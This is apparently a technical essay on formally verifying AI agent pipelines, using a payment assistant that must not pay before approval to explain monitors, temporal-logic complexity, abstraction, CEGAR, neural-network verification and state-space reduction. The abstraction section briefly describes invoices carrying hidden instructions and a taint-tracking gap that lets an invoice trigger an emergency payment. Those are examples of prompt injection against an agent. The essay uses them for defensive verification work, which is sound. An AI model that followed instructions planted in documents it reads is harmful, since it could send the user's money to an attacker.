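The payment assistant has up to 1,474,560 states because its four components and ten flags can change independently. If its designer writes the workflow as a single graph with one node active at a time, the payment rule is easy to check by hand. This and similar restrictions either remove the worst-case hardness of composed pipelines or make it depend on a quantity the designer can keep small. Each also excludes some pipelines or rules.

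### The product of a workflow graph and a monitor

Suppose the assistant's workflow has ten nodes:

| Node | Next node |
|---|---|
| 1. Receive request | 2 |
| 2. Find invoice | 3 |
| 3. Check supplier | 4 if known, 9 if unknown |
| 4. Check amount | 5, or 8 if the amount is small |
| 5. Ask the desk | 6 or 7 |
| 6. Approved | 8 |
| 7. Refused | 9 |
| 8. Pay | 9 if the payment succeeds, 4 if it fails |
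| 9. Report | 10 |
| 10. Finished | 10 |

The proposition *approve* is true at node 6, and *pay* is true at node 8. The monitor for "no payment before approval" has three states: *waiting*, *cleared* and *violated*. Each state of the product pairs a node with the monitor's state after reading that node's labels. The graph has 10 nodes and 14 edges, so the product has at most 10 × 3 = 30 states and 14 × 3 = 42 transitions.

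A breadth-first search starts from (1, *waiting*) and reaches (2, *waiting*), (3, *waiting*) and (4, *waiting*) in turn. The shortcut for small amounts then leads to (8, *violated*). The search stops and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, a shortest possible error trace.

If the designer deletes the shortcut, the search reaches 15 pairs in total, eight with *waiting* and seven with *cleared*. Node 4 appears in two of them because the assistant can check an amount before any approval or after an approved payment fails. No reachable pair contains *violated*, so the rule holds on every run of the graph, however many payments fail. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph times the size of the monitor. Agentproof, a checker for agent workflows, uses the same product of graph and monitor.

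However, the graph records only the current node. Suppose the designer keeps the shortcut but lets the orchestrator take it only when a flag shows that the desk has approved the supplier in advance. The graph still contains both branches, so the search still reports the trace through the shortcut. Adding the flag to the model removes this false alarm but doubles the number of nodes. With ten flags there are 10,240 nodes, which is still easy to check, but with 40 there are about 10¹³. The single graph therefore removes the hardness only for workflows that need few flags, because the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of flags.

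### Checking many rules

A company might have twelve rules of the same kind, each requiring a different approval before a different action. Combining their three-state monitors into one that tracks every combination gives 3¹² = 531,441 states. Merging all combinations that contain a violation leaves 2¹² + 1 = 4,097. No deterministic monitor can have fewer states, because for any two different sets of approvals, some action is allowed after one set and forbidden after the other. The product of this monitor with the ten-node graph can have 40,970 pairs.

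Twelve separate searches cover at most 12 × 30 = 360 pairs. They give the same verdict as one combined search, because all runs satisfy the twelve rules together exactly when they satisfy each rule separately. Splitting a policy this way prevents the number of pairs from growing exponentially with the number of rules, without requiring the designer to give anything up.

Checking rules separately works only when the policy joins them with "and". Suppose a policy requires that, in every run, either the desk approves every payment or an auditor reads every report. Some runs may break the first half and others the second, with no run breaking both. The pipeline then satisfies the policy but fails a separate check of each half. Policies of the form "if the supplier database behaves correctly, then…" have the same problem because they are also disjunctions.

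### How large the monitor for one rule can be

A single rule can also require an enormous monitor. Suppose the assistant logs an n-bit code for each request and, when an *audit* event occurs, must issue an n-bit code that is not already in the log. Kupferman and Vardi used a rule of this form, which has an LTL formula of length quadratic in n.

As with sets of approvals, a deterministic monitor needs a different state for every set of codes that may have appeared. There are 2ⁿ codes of n bits, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) sets. Five-bit codes require about 4.3 billion states, and six-bit codes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

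A nondeterministic automaton can guess which earlier code the assistant will repeat and store only that one, so it needs only singly exponentially many states. But this automaton misses some bad prefixes. For example, if all 32 five-bit codes have appeared, the rule is already broken at the *audit* event, before the assistant issues anything. Kupferman and Vardi proved that even a nondeterministic automaton needs doubly exponential size to recognise every bad prefix.

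Catching at least one bad prefix of each violating run is enough to find violations before deployment. Kupferman and Vardi left open whether an automaton of singly exponential size can always do this. Kupferman and Lampert proved that it can in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*. Their construction uses two Büchi automata, one with m states that accepts the violating runs and one with m′ states that accepts the complying runs. The new automaton follows the first and counts its visits to accepting states.

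Every violating run's count eventually exceeds m × m′, and every finite history whose count exceeds m × m′ is a bad prefix. To prove the second claim, suppose such a history could still continue into a complying run. The second automaton then has a path through it. There are only m × m′ pairs of states, one from each automaton, so two of the visits must occur at the same pair. Repeating the stretch between these visits forever gives a run that the first automaton accepts, so the run violates the rule. But each of its finite prefixes can still continue into a complying run, which is impossible for a safety property. For an LTL formula, m and m′ are at most exponential in the formula's length, and so is the size of the automaton with its counter.

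Some automata report a violation later than necessary. In a small example of Kupferman and Vardi's, an automaton for "p always holds" reports the violation one step late. In a search before deployment, the only disadvantage is that error traces may be longer than necessary. A gate can't use such an automaton safely, because the automaton may report a payment only after the money has gone.

Rule authors can often avoid the problem. Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix informative if it shows the whole reason for the violation. For example, the formula G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)) means the same as G p, but a single state without p is a bad prefix and not an informative one, because recognizing the violation also requires knowing that q cannot be both true and false in the next state. If every bad prefix is informative, a nondeterministic automaton of singly exponential size accepts all of them. A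 polynomial-space test detects the worst formulas, those for which some violating run has no informative prefix, and Kupferman and Vardi suggest telling the author that such a formula is needlessly complicated.

### Writing rules about the past

Authors can also write safety rules with operators that look backwards. O φ ("once") holds if φ holds now or held at some earlier position, Y φ ("yesterday") holds if φ held at the previous position, and φ S ψ ("since") holds if ψ holds now or held earlier and φ has held at every position after that. The payment rule becomes

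G(*pay* ⇒ O *approve*).

The version that requires a new approval for each request is G(*pay* ⇒ (¬*new* S *approve*)), which means that at every payment, no new request has arrived since the last approval.

*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that such rules have small deterministic monitors. The monitor stores one bit for each subformula and computes the new bits from the old bits and the current event. For example, φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. The number of monitor states is therefore at most singly exponential in the length of the rule. A gate can run the same monitor and only has to update the bits before each action.

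Every safety property that LTL can express has an equivalent of the form G φ in which φ refers only to the past and present, so this restriction excludes none of them. But the equivalent can be much longer. The rule about unused codes needs a deterministic monitor with 2^(2ⁿ) states, so its past-time version must be at least proportional to 2ⁿ in length, compared with n² for the original formula. The restriction therefore moves part of the complexity into the length of the rule, which is still useful because an author will notice a rule that runs to thousands of lines before anyone tries to check it.

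### Fragments of LTL and CTL

Another approach is to limit which operators a formula may use or how deeply it may nest them. Demri and Schnoebelen classified the fragments of LTL in this way, extending Sistla and Clarke's results from 1985. They ask whether some run satisfies a formula, so their NP-complete cases become coNP-complete when the formula has to hold on all runs:

| Formulas allowed | Cost on an explicit graph |
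|---|---|
| F and G only | coNP-complete |
| X only | coNP-complete |
| F, G and X | PSPACE-complete |
| F, G and X, nested to a fixed depth of at least one | coNP-complete |
| U, without nesting | coNP-complete |
| U, nested to depth two | PSPACE-complete |
| U and X, with a fixed depth of at least one and a fixed number of propositions | NL-complete |

Formulas without nesting are easier to check because they have short counterexamples. At most one position in a run is enough to show whether a given "until" holds on it. An algorithm can keep these positions and cut out the detours between them. This leaves a path of at most |φ| × |M| steps followed by a loop of at most |M| steps, where |φ| is the length of the formula and |M| is the size of the graph. A machine can guess and check such a run in polynomial time.

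For F, G and X with a fixed nesting depth k, the proof replaces each state with a window of k + 1 consecutive states, so that "next" can be checked within the current window. The graph can grow from |M| to about |M|^(k+1) states, which for k = 3 turns 1,000 states into as many as 10¹². Fixing k thus lowers the complexity class, but the size of the graph can still grow exponentially with k.

The payment rule has two propositions and no nesting, and the version for repeated requests has three propositions and depth two. Both belong to the row of the table with the lowest complexity. Only finitely many formulas in that row differ in meaning, so restricting formulas to that row amounts to fixing the formula in advance. A long policy with many different propositions falls outside that row, which is another reason to check its rules one at a time.

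Demri and Schnoebelen found that most fragments of LTL are already as hard to check as the full logic at nesting depth two. They concluded that their results do not justify the explanation often given for the success of LTL model checkers, which is that practical formulas are usually nested only two or three levels deep. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) extended the classification to restrictions on the Boolean operators and determined for almost all combinations whether the problem is in P or NP-hard.

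CTL model checking takes polynomial time on explicit graphs, and restricting the formulas can let many processors speed it up further. *Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2009) shows that the problem is P-complete for every non-empty set of CTL operators. Theorists believe that P-complete problems have no fast parallel algorithms. The complexity drops only if no temporal operator stands under a negation and the formula uses either just EX and EF or just AX and AG. The problem is then complete for LOGCFL, a class inside P whose problems a parallel machine with polynomially many processors can solve in O(log² n) time.

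Safety checks can use this exception. The CTL form of the payment rule contains an "until", but after we compose the pipeline with the monitor, we only need to check AG ¬*violated*.

None of these fragments helps when the input is a list of components. The formula G ¬*bad* has one operator, one proposition and no nesting, yet checking it on a composed pipeline is PSPACE-complete. To make composed pipelines easier to check while still allowing such formulas, the designer has to restrict the pipeline.

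### Runs that end

Many agent jobs end after a finite number of steps, and LTLf describes such finite runs with the same syntax as LTL. At the last position, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next position. The formula ¬X *true* therefore holds only there, so an LTLf formula can refer to a position such as "three steps before the end".

In *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) studied LTLf model checking to verify controllers that synthesis tools generate automatically. They proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking, for systems whose runs end in a terminal state. Some synthesis tools instead produce systems that run forever, where a run counts as correct if at least one of its finite prefixes satisfies the formula. For these systems, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

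The increase arises because a counterexample is now a run on which every prefix violates the formula, and the formula can examine the events just before the end of each prefix. Bansal and colleagues use a condition similar to the rule about unused codes. If a run ends with an n-bit code after a certain marker, the same code must also appear before the marker. A single finite run has to meet this condition only for its last code, but if every prefix has to meet it, every code after the marker must also appear before it, so an automaton has to store the whole set of earlier codes. Even a nondeterministic automaton then needs 2^(2^Ω(n)) states. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that synthesis tools generate terminating systems.

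The convention is also wrong for prohibitions. The first step of a run satisfies ¬*pay* W *approve* by itself unless the assistant starts by paying. Almost any pipeline that runs forever would therefore pass the check, whatever it pays for later. A safety rule has to hold on every prefix. The logic LTLf+ of Aminof and colleagues makes this choice explicit by putting "every prefix" or "some prefix" in front of an LTLf formula:

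| Meaning of the formula | Suitable for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole finite run satisfies it | Jobs that end | PSPACE-complete |
| Some prefix satisfies it | Goals of a service that runs forever | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Every prefix satisfies it | Prohibitions on such a service | PSPACE-complete |

The third case is easier to check than the second because a single bad prefix is a complete counterexample. An algorithm can search for one with a nondeterministic automaton of singly exponential size, generating its states as needed. However, requiring a goal to hold on every prefix makes it far too strict. "Eventually *approve*" would have to hold on the prefix of length one, so the desk would have to approve the request in the first step.

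Finite runs avoid an exponential increase caused by the "some prefix" convention, but checking is no easier than in ordinary LTL. The designer also gives up rules that span several jobs. If each invoice is a separate run, no formula about single runs can express "never pay the same invoice twice" when the second payment happens in a later job.

### Few components, no loops or few steps

The simplest restriction on the system is to fix the number of components, k. The running time nᵏ, which Demri and colleagues analysed, is then polynomial in n, but its exponent still grows with k.

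Forbidding loops has a stronger effect. Suppose no component can return to a local state after leaving it, although it may stay in the same state for any number of steps. Every step that changes the composed state then moves at least one component forward. If the payment assistant's components and flags had no loops, they could make at most

11 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 10 = 33

moves in total: 11 for the orchestrator, 5 for the retriever, 4 for the payment tool, 3 for the desk and one for each flag. Any violation would therefore have an error trace of at most 33 steps, instead of a possible million or more. In general, the length of the trace is at most the number of local states in the description, so it can serve as a short certificate that the rule fails. This puts the safety check in coNP.

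Exact checking is also coNP-hard, even without loops. For any Boolean formula, such as (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (b ∨ c), one can build a pipeline that sets a flag for each variable once, to either true or false. The orchestrator then goes through the clauses in order and can pass each one only if at least one flag makes it true. It can reach its last node exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so proving that this node is unreachable amounts to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable.

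Without loops, the pipeline cannot have retries, flags that can be cleared and set again, or assistants that handle one invoice after another. The designer can still allow a limited number of retries by making a separate copy of the local states involved for each retry. If the orchestrator takes part in every step, only the orchestrator needs to be free of loops. Each run of the example then ends after at most 11 steps, however often the other components revisit their states.

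A limit on the number of steps works in the same way. If the orchestrator stops every run after b steps, an error trace contains at most b + 1 composed states, each of which is small to write down. If b is written in unary, the input is at least as long as the longest run, and the check is coNP-complete. Writing b in decimal or binary removes this advantage. A limit of 1,474,560 steps takes only 21 bits to write, but it is too large to exclude any state that the assistant can reach.

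Tools often translate such a bounded check into a Boolean formula and give it to a satisfiability solver. One state of the payment assistant takes 22 bits, and a run of 33 steps has 34 states, so the formula needs 34 × 22 = 748 variables for the states and some more for the actions. The solver looks for values that describe a legal run ending in a violation. If there are none, the rule holds for all runs of up to 33 steps. This is a full proof only if the pipeline cannot run for more than 33 steps.

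### Sub-agents arranged in a tree

Many pipelines have a tree-like structure, in which a main agent gives tasks to sub-agents, which may have sub-agents of their own. Restricting each agent to communicating only with its parent and children does not by itself remove the PSPACE-hardness. In the Turing machine construction with one process per tape cell, each process communicates only with its two neighbours, so the communication graph is a chain, which is a kind of tree.

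Checking does become polynomial if the agents also follow a strict call-and-return discipline:

- A parent that calls a child does nothing else until the child replies.
- A child returns to its initial state after each reply.
- Agents share no memory outside their requests and replies.

The summarisation algorithm for nested sub-tasks then works on a fixed set of agents, starting at the bottom of the tree. For each request and each state of the monitor, it records the possible replies and the monitor's possible states afterwards. These results replace the call in the parent's graph.

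For example, suppose ten agents form a chain, each with 50 local states and five kinds of request, and the monitor has three states. When all ten agents are active, they can have up to 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, combinations of local states. The algorithm examines each agent separately, considering 5 × 3 = 15 ways to enter it and, for each, at most 50 × 3 = 150 pairs of local state and monitor state. This makes at most 2,250 cases per agent and 22,500 in total.

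This restriction removes the exponential growth, but it excludes sub-agents that work in parallel or keep notes between calls. Agents can share memory only if the model includes the memory's contents in every request and reply. Ten shared true-or-false flags multiply the number of ways to enter each agent by 1,024, so the growth becomes exponential again, this time in the number of flags.

### Workflow nets

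Workflow nets are Petri nets that allow parallel branches but must have a single place for the start of a case, such as an invoice, and a single place for its end. The usual correctness condition is soundness, which requires that the net can still reach its final configuration from every configuration it can reach. For example, an unsound payment workflow might wait forever for a second approval that no branch requests.

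Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022), in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*, determined the complexity of the three main variants of soundness. Classical soundness, which concerns a single case, and structural soundness, which asks whether the net works for some number of simultaneous cases, are both EXPSPACE-complete. Generalised soundness, which requires the net to work for every number of cases, is a stronger requirement but easier to check, since it is only PSPACE-complete.

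Wil van der Aalst showed in the 1990s that checking classical soundness takes polynomial time for free-choice nets. In a free-choice net, any two transitions that compete for a token have exactly the same input places. When one can fire, the other can too, so the choice between them cannot depend on the progress of a parallel branch. For example, "approve" and "refuse" may both need just a pending request. If "approve" also needs a token showing that a parallel fraud check has finished, the net is no longer free-choice.

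The free-choice condition therefore removes all the hardness of checking soundness. In return, the designer must accept that a decision can depend on another branch only if the workflow waits for that branch first. The net also does not represent data, so every outcome of a decision counts as possible, whatever the amount on the invoice.

The polynomial algorithm does not extend to the payment rule. A soundness check can show that every invoice can still reach the end of the workflow, but not that approval comes before payment. Adding the monitor to the net would require two versions of the payment transition, one for *waiting* and one for *cleared*. Both would need the token "ready to pay", but each would also need a token from a different monitor place, so the net would no longer be free-choice.

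## Abstraction and state-space reduction: what they preserve and what they save

Many pipelines don't fit a single workflow graph, a call-and-return tree or a free-choice net. An engineer can verify such a pipeline without changing it by checking a simpler model of it, using a search method that doesn't visit states one at a time, or doing both.

### Why a proof about a coarser model carries over

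An over-approximation is a model that contains every run of the real system and possibly more. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) describes the standard way to build one, called existential abstraction. A function h maps each concrete state to an abstract state, usually with many concrete states sharing one abstract state. An abstract state is initial if at least one of its concrete states is initial. The model can move from abstract state u to v if at least one concrete state in u has a transition to one in v. We also assume that h merges only states with the same labels, so that each abstract state has well-defined labels.

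Every real run s₀ s₁ s₂ … has a matching run h(s₀) h(s₁) h(s₂) … in the model, with the same labels. This is a run of the model because h(s₀) is initial whenever s₀ is, and the model can move from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁) whenever the system can move from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁. If a real run broke the payment rule, the matching run would break it too. Therefore, if every run of the model satisfies the rule, so does every real run.

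This argument applies to any LTL formula, including liveness properties. Rümmer notes that existential abstraction also preserves ACTL*, the part of CTL* that uses only the path quantifier "on all paths".

The reverse fails because the model can join pieces of different runs. Suppose h merges two states in which a request is pending, one with a known supplier and one with an unknown supplier. If the real assistant can reach only the state with the known supplier, but only the other state leads to a manual override, the model can still reach the override. A property saying that some run exists therefore does not transfer:

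| Verdict in the model | Property of all runs, such as "no payment before approval" | Existence of a run, such as "the assistant can reach a reply" |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds in reality | No conclusion, because the run may be spurious |
| Fails | No conclusion, because the counterexample may be spurious | Fails in reality |

AG EF *idle* mixes universal and existential path quantifiers, so neither a true nor a false verdict on the abstract model carries over to the original. A log of one real run that ends in a reply is enough to prove, without a model, that the assistant can reach a reply.

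Simplifications that remove runs, such as Merz's network intruder that can remember only one message, can hide real errors. Merz warns that coarse models can do this and can also produce counterexamples that no real run matches, so an engineer needs to know whether each simplification adds runs or removes them. If every change adds runs, the engineer can simplify the components one at a time, because when each simplified component can make every move of its original, the simplified system can make every move of the original system.

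### Three abstractions of the payment assistant

**Language models as oracles.** Suppose the assistant's language model may propose "ask the desk", "pay" or "stop", and the orchestrator treats any other output as an error. If we treat the language model as an oracle, each call can have any of these four outcomes, whatever text the language model has read. The model of the pipeline then contains every real run, including runs in which an invoice contains hidden instructions, and a proof still holds if the company changes language models.

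The disadvantage is that the proof cannot rely on the language model's judgement. If only the language model compares new invoices with old ones, the rule "never pay the same invoice twice" fails in the abstract model, however accurate the comparison is. Most liveness properties also fail, because the oracle may request the same document forever. The list of outcomes must also be complete. If the language model can run shell commands that bypass the orchestrator, the abstract model omits real runs.

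A model can replace a loop's counter with a free choice, after each pass, between another pass and leaving the loop. If an orchestrator checks every line of an invoice in a loop, for example, the model covers invoices of any length with a fixed number of states. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (*CaMeLoT*, 2026) use this abstraction in a tool that checks agents' plans, and they acknowledge that the tool may block some safe plans.

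The model can replace each value with one bit that records whether an outsider may have influenced it. Constants in the program and the employee's request are trusted, while invoices and web pages are tainted. A value computed from several others is tainted if any of them is. Four data fields have 2⁴ = 16 combinations instead of infinitely many. Wherever the orchestrator branches on a dropped value, the model allows both branches. The rule "never pay a tainted recipient" becomes G(*pay* ⇒ ¬*tainted*), where *tainted* refers to the recipient field.

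This treatment can be too strict. Suppose the orchestrator uses the supplier's name on the invoice to look up an account in the company's supplier table. The account number is tainted because it depends on the invoice, even though the lookup can only return accounts the company has listed. The engineer can declare the lookup's results trusted, but then an attacker can still choose which listed supplier gets the money.

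Simple taint tracking can also be too lenient. If the orchestrator pays a fixed emergency account whenever an invoice contains the word "urgent", the account number is a constant and therefore trusted, even though whoever wrote the invoice triggered the payment. To catch this, the model must also taint every value the orchestrator sets inside a branch that depends on tainted data, which causes more false alarms.

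### Removing a false alarm step by step

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) starts with a coarse model and adds detail only where a false alarm shows it is needed. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues wrote in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* that abstraction had typically been manual work that took "considerable creativity and insight". Their method generates the initial model automatically from the program's control structures.

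Suppose a company requires two approvals before any payment, and its orchestrator runs this program:

1. Set i to 0.
2. If i < 2, go to line 3. Otherwise, go to line 5.
3. Ask the next approver, and end the job if the answer is no.
4. Add 1 to i and go back to line 2.
5. Pay.

The program is correct, but the tool has to prove this without tracking i exactly. It uses predicate abstraction, in which the abstract state records only whether certain formulas, called predicates, are true. A model with k predicates has up to 2ᵏ combinations of truth values for each line of the program.

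In the first round, the tool starts without predicates, so the model contains only the line number and a monitor that counts approvals. Line 2 becomes a free choice, and the model checker finds the trace 1, 2, 5, in which the program pays without any approval. The tool then checks this counterexample against the real program and finds that it is spurious, because it would require both i = 0 after line 1 and i ≥ 2 at line 2.

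The tool can choose a new predicate by computing a Craig interpolant. The trace gives two contradictory formulas, A for the steps up to some point and B for the steps after it. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only variables that A and B share. Here A is i = 0, B is i ≥ 2, and i < 2 is an interpolant.

In round two, the model records whether i < 2. Line 1 makes this predicate true, so the loop can no longer end before the first approval. But if i < 2 before line 4, then i may be 1 or 2 afterwards, so the model allows both truth values. The model checker finds the trace 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 5, which pays after only one approval. The real program can't follow this trace either, because i is 1 at the second visit to line 2. An interpolant for the point just after line 1 is i < 1.

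In the third round, the model uses the predicates i < 1 and i < 2 to distinguish three cases: i is 0, i is 1, or i is at least 2. The loop can end only after two approvals, so no payment violates the rule. Because the model contains every run of the real program, the proof also holds for that program.

On a finite-state pipeline, CEGAR always ends if each round eliminates a spurious trace, because each round then splits at least one abstract state and there are only finitely many concrete states to separate. But it can take many rounds. If the company required 1,000 approvals, the tool might add the predicates i < 1, i < 2, and so on up to i < 1,000. The single predicate "i equals the number of approvals so far" would work for any number of approvers, but the tool may not find it. On programs with unbounded data, the rounds may never end. The refined model can also become as large as the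 concrete model.

### Can a tool analyse the neural network itself?

Treating a language model as an oracle leaves out everything it learned in training. Analyzing the network could in principle rule out some outputs and so remove false alarms. But the analysis needs a specification, and nobody has a formula that separates misleading invoices from honest ones. Many companies also use language models through an online service, without access to the weights. Even with a specification and the weights, the computation would be far beyond current methods.

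In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify much smaller agents. These are recurrent neural networks, which carry a list of numbers (the hidden state) from one step to the next. The environment is nondeterministic, and each agent may see only part of it. The properties to check are LTL formulas about linear inequalities, such as "the lander's tilt stays below π/30". Checking formulas about a fixed number of steps is decidable, but Hosseini and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable.

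The method covers networks whose outputs are piecewise linear in their inputs. A typical unit computes ReLU(x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Hosseini and colleagues first try bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for every unit, step by step. This is fast, but it is an over-approximation. In one of their examples, inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the network updates its output z by

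z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z),

starting from z = 0. Bound propagation treats the two inner terms as independent, so it allows the first to be 1 while the second is 0. The upper limit on z then rises to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps, and the method cannot prove z ≤ 2 after the third. In reality, the first term is never larger than the second, because both depend on the same inputs, and z stays at 0.

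If bound propagation fails, the tool translates the network and the environment into exact constraints for a mixed-integer solver, with an on/off variable for each ReLU unit at each step. The calculated limits settle some of these variables in advance, which Hosseini and colleagues call adaptive splitting. They compared this with two earlier methods on a simulated moon lander controlled by two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The ranges cover three limits on the lander's tilt:

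| Steps | Unrolling the network into a larger one | Exact constraints alone | With bound propagation and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 10 | Over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

With 64 units, ten steps can require 640 on/off variables, which have more than 10¹⁹² combinations. The solver avoids checking nearly all of them, but its worst-case running time is still exponential. In another experiment, with two or four agents, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

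Hosseini and colleagues also proved some properties for runs of any length. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they proved within 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole upright forever. A network with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to verify, and two of its four checks hit the time limit of 10,000 seconds. Both networks have 32 units in total, so the number of units is a poor predictor of verification time. The physics of these tasks is not piecewise linear, so the proofs cover piecewise-linear approximations of it.

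The moon lander's network has a few thousand parameters and takes five numbers as input at each step, while large language models have billions of parameters and take thousands of tokens. Language models also multiply internal values by one another, so they are not piecewise linear. Better solvers alone are unlikely to overcome these differences, so treating language models as oracles remains the practical choice.

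### Diagrams that represent large sets of states

Even after abstraction, the composed model may have too many states to list. Checking it is PSPACE-complete, and current search methods are fast on some pipelines but take exponential time on others.

A binary decision diagram represents a set of states as a flowchart that tests one bit at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The tool stores identical parts only once. To find all reachable states, it starts with the diagram for the initial states and repeatedly adds the successors of every state in the set, using one operation per step. Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used such diagrams in 1992 to check systems with more than 10²⁰ states, roughly 70 trillion times as many as the payment assistant has.

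The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the bits. Suppose two agents each keep a copy of the ten memory flags, and the copies always match. If each flag in one copy is followed by the same flag in the other, the diagram has 32 nodes. If all ten flags of one agent come before those of the other, it has 3,071, because it needs a separate node halfway through for each of the 1,024 combinations. Beate Bollig and Ingo Wegener proved in 1996 that deciding whether an order can be improved is NP-complete. For some functions, such as the middle bit of a product of two numbers, every order gives a diagram of exponential size.

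### From bounded searches to full proofs

A bounded check with a satisfiability solver, such as the one of 33 steps, says nothing about longer runs. To cover runs of every length, a tool can look for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every initial state.
- No transition leads out of it.
- It contains no bad state.

The condition "the monitor has not reached *violated*" is usually not an invariant by itself. If the payment tool is preparing a payment while the monitor is still *waiting*, the pipeline can move to a violation in one step, even if it can never reach that earlier state. If the orchestrator lets the tool start preparing only when the monitor is *cleared*, it is enough to add the requirement that the monitor is *cleared* whenever the tool is preparing or sending. A solver can confirm the three properties for this stronger condition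 without listing the 4,423,680 combined states of pipeline and monitor.

Rümmer describes two ways to find invariants automatically, one of which is interpolation-based model checking, introduced by Kenneth McMillan in 2003. It starts with an ordinary bounded search. If the solver finds no violation within k steps, the tool extracts an interpolant from the solver's proof. The interpolant describes a set that contains every state reachable in one step but omits details the proof did not need. The tool adds this set to its starting states and searches again, repeating until the set stops growing. If a search from the enlarged set finds a violation, it may be spurious, so the tool has to start over with a larger k. For finite-state systems, a large enough k always works.

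IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, examines individual states instead of long runs. When it finds a state from which the pipeline could break the rule, it uses the solver to check whether the pipeline can reach that state. If the pipeline can't, IC3 tries to remove details from the state's description, as long as every state that fits the shorter description is also unreachable. In the example, the description might include the orchestrator's position, the retriever's state, the desk's state and all ten flags, but only "tool preparing, monitor waiting" matters. Excluding that combination eliminates 12 × 6 × 4 × 1,024 = 294,912 states at once.

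This works well when a few short conditions are enough to prove the pipeline safe. If every safe pipeline had an invariant of polynomial length, a nondeterministic machine could guess the invariant and check it with a satisfiability solver. The verification problem, which is PSPACE-complete, would then belong to a class only slightly above NP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Some safe pipelines therefore probably have no invariant of polynomial length, and no method based on finding an invariant can be fast on them.

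### Skipping equivalent orders and identical workers

Independent actions lead to the same result in any order. If ten agents each perform one local step, the steps can occur in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Partial-order reduction explores only some of these orders, and in the best case just one, which passes through 11 states.

The tool may postpone the desk's actions and explore only the retriever's "parse document" if nothing the other components do in the meantime can interfere with parsing, parsing does not change any proposition in the rule, and the search does not postpone the other actions forever by going round a cycle. The rule also must not contain "next", because the reduction changes which events are adjacent, and the payment rule qualifies. Checking exactly whether other components could interfere later is as hard as the original reachability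 problem, so tools use simpler tests that miss some possible reductions. If all agents read and write the same memory flags, hardly any actions are independent and the method saves almost nothing.

Symmetry reduction helps when a pipeline has identical workers. The survey *Symmetry in temporal logic model checking* (2006) describes the problem as repeated checking of symmetrically equivalent areas of the state space. Ten workers with five local states each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations of states. If the workers are interchangeable, the model checker can record only how many are in each state, as a Petri net does, which leaves 1,001 combinations.

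The rule being checked must be symmetric too. For "worker 3 never sends a payment", the tool can treat only the other nine workers as interchangeable. Workers with different neighbours or priorities are not fully interchangeable. In such systems, deciding whether two states are equivalent can be as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical up to renaming. In the construction that proves PSPACE-hardness, each component represents a different tape cell with its own neighbours, so symmetry does not help there.

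### Checking components separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces part of the pipeline with a short description of what the rest needs from it. For example, suppose the orchestrator starts the payment tool only after it receives the message "granted". The engineer can split the proof into two checks:

1. **The desk keeps its promise.** It sends "granted" only after it has been in its approved state. This check combines the desk's four states with a three-state monitor, giving at most 12 states.
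2. **The promise is enough.** The engineer replaces the desk with a two-state component that may do anything except send "granted" before an approval. Combined with the orchestrator, the payment tool and the monitor for the payment rule, this gives at most 12 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 360 states. The retriever and the memory flags become free choices.

Together, the two checks cover at most 372 states instead of 4,423,680. The method is sound because the two-state component over-approximates the desk, so the small model contains every run of the whole pipeline.

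Circular reasoning about components can be unsound. If the orchestrator behaves correctly only when the payment tool does, and the tool only when the orchestrator does, both could fail together. For safety properties, the reasoning is valid if each component meets its guarantee in the next step whenever the other has met its own at every step so far, because then neither can be the first to fail.

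Splitting the proof saves work only if a small assumption can be found. If the orchestrator's behaviour depends on the desk's entire history, the assumption may have to be as large as the desk itself, in which case there is no saving.

### Where assumptions about tools come from

The payment tool's five states are also an assumption, because the real program has far more. A tool contract specifies what the program may do, for example "each call either sends the stated amount once or returns an error and sends nothing". Engineers usually take such contracts from documentation and tests, which do not cover every input.

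Machine-checked proofs can provide stronger evidence. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs to try to crash it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the AI model Claude proved that, for 239 such tests, every input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, verified each proof.

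A proof that a program has no memory errors can simplify the model of a pipeline. If the program that reads invoices has a memory error, a malicious invoice might make it run the attacker's code. A sound model would then have to include every action the program has permission to take. If a proof rules out memory errors, the program can be modelled as a much simpler component that reads an invoice and returns some result.

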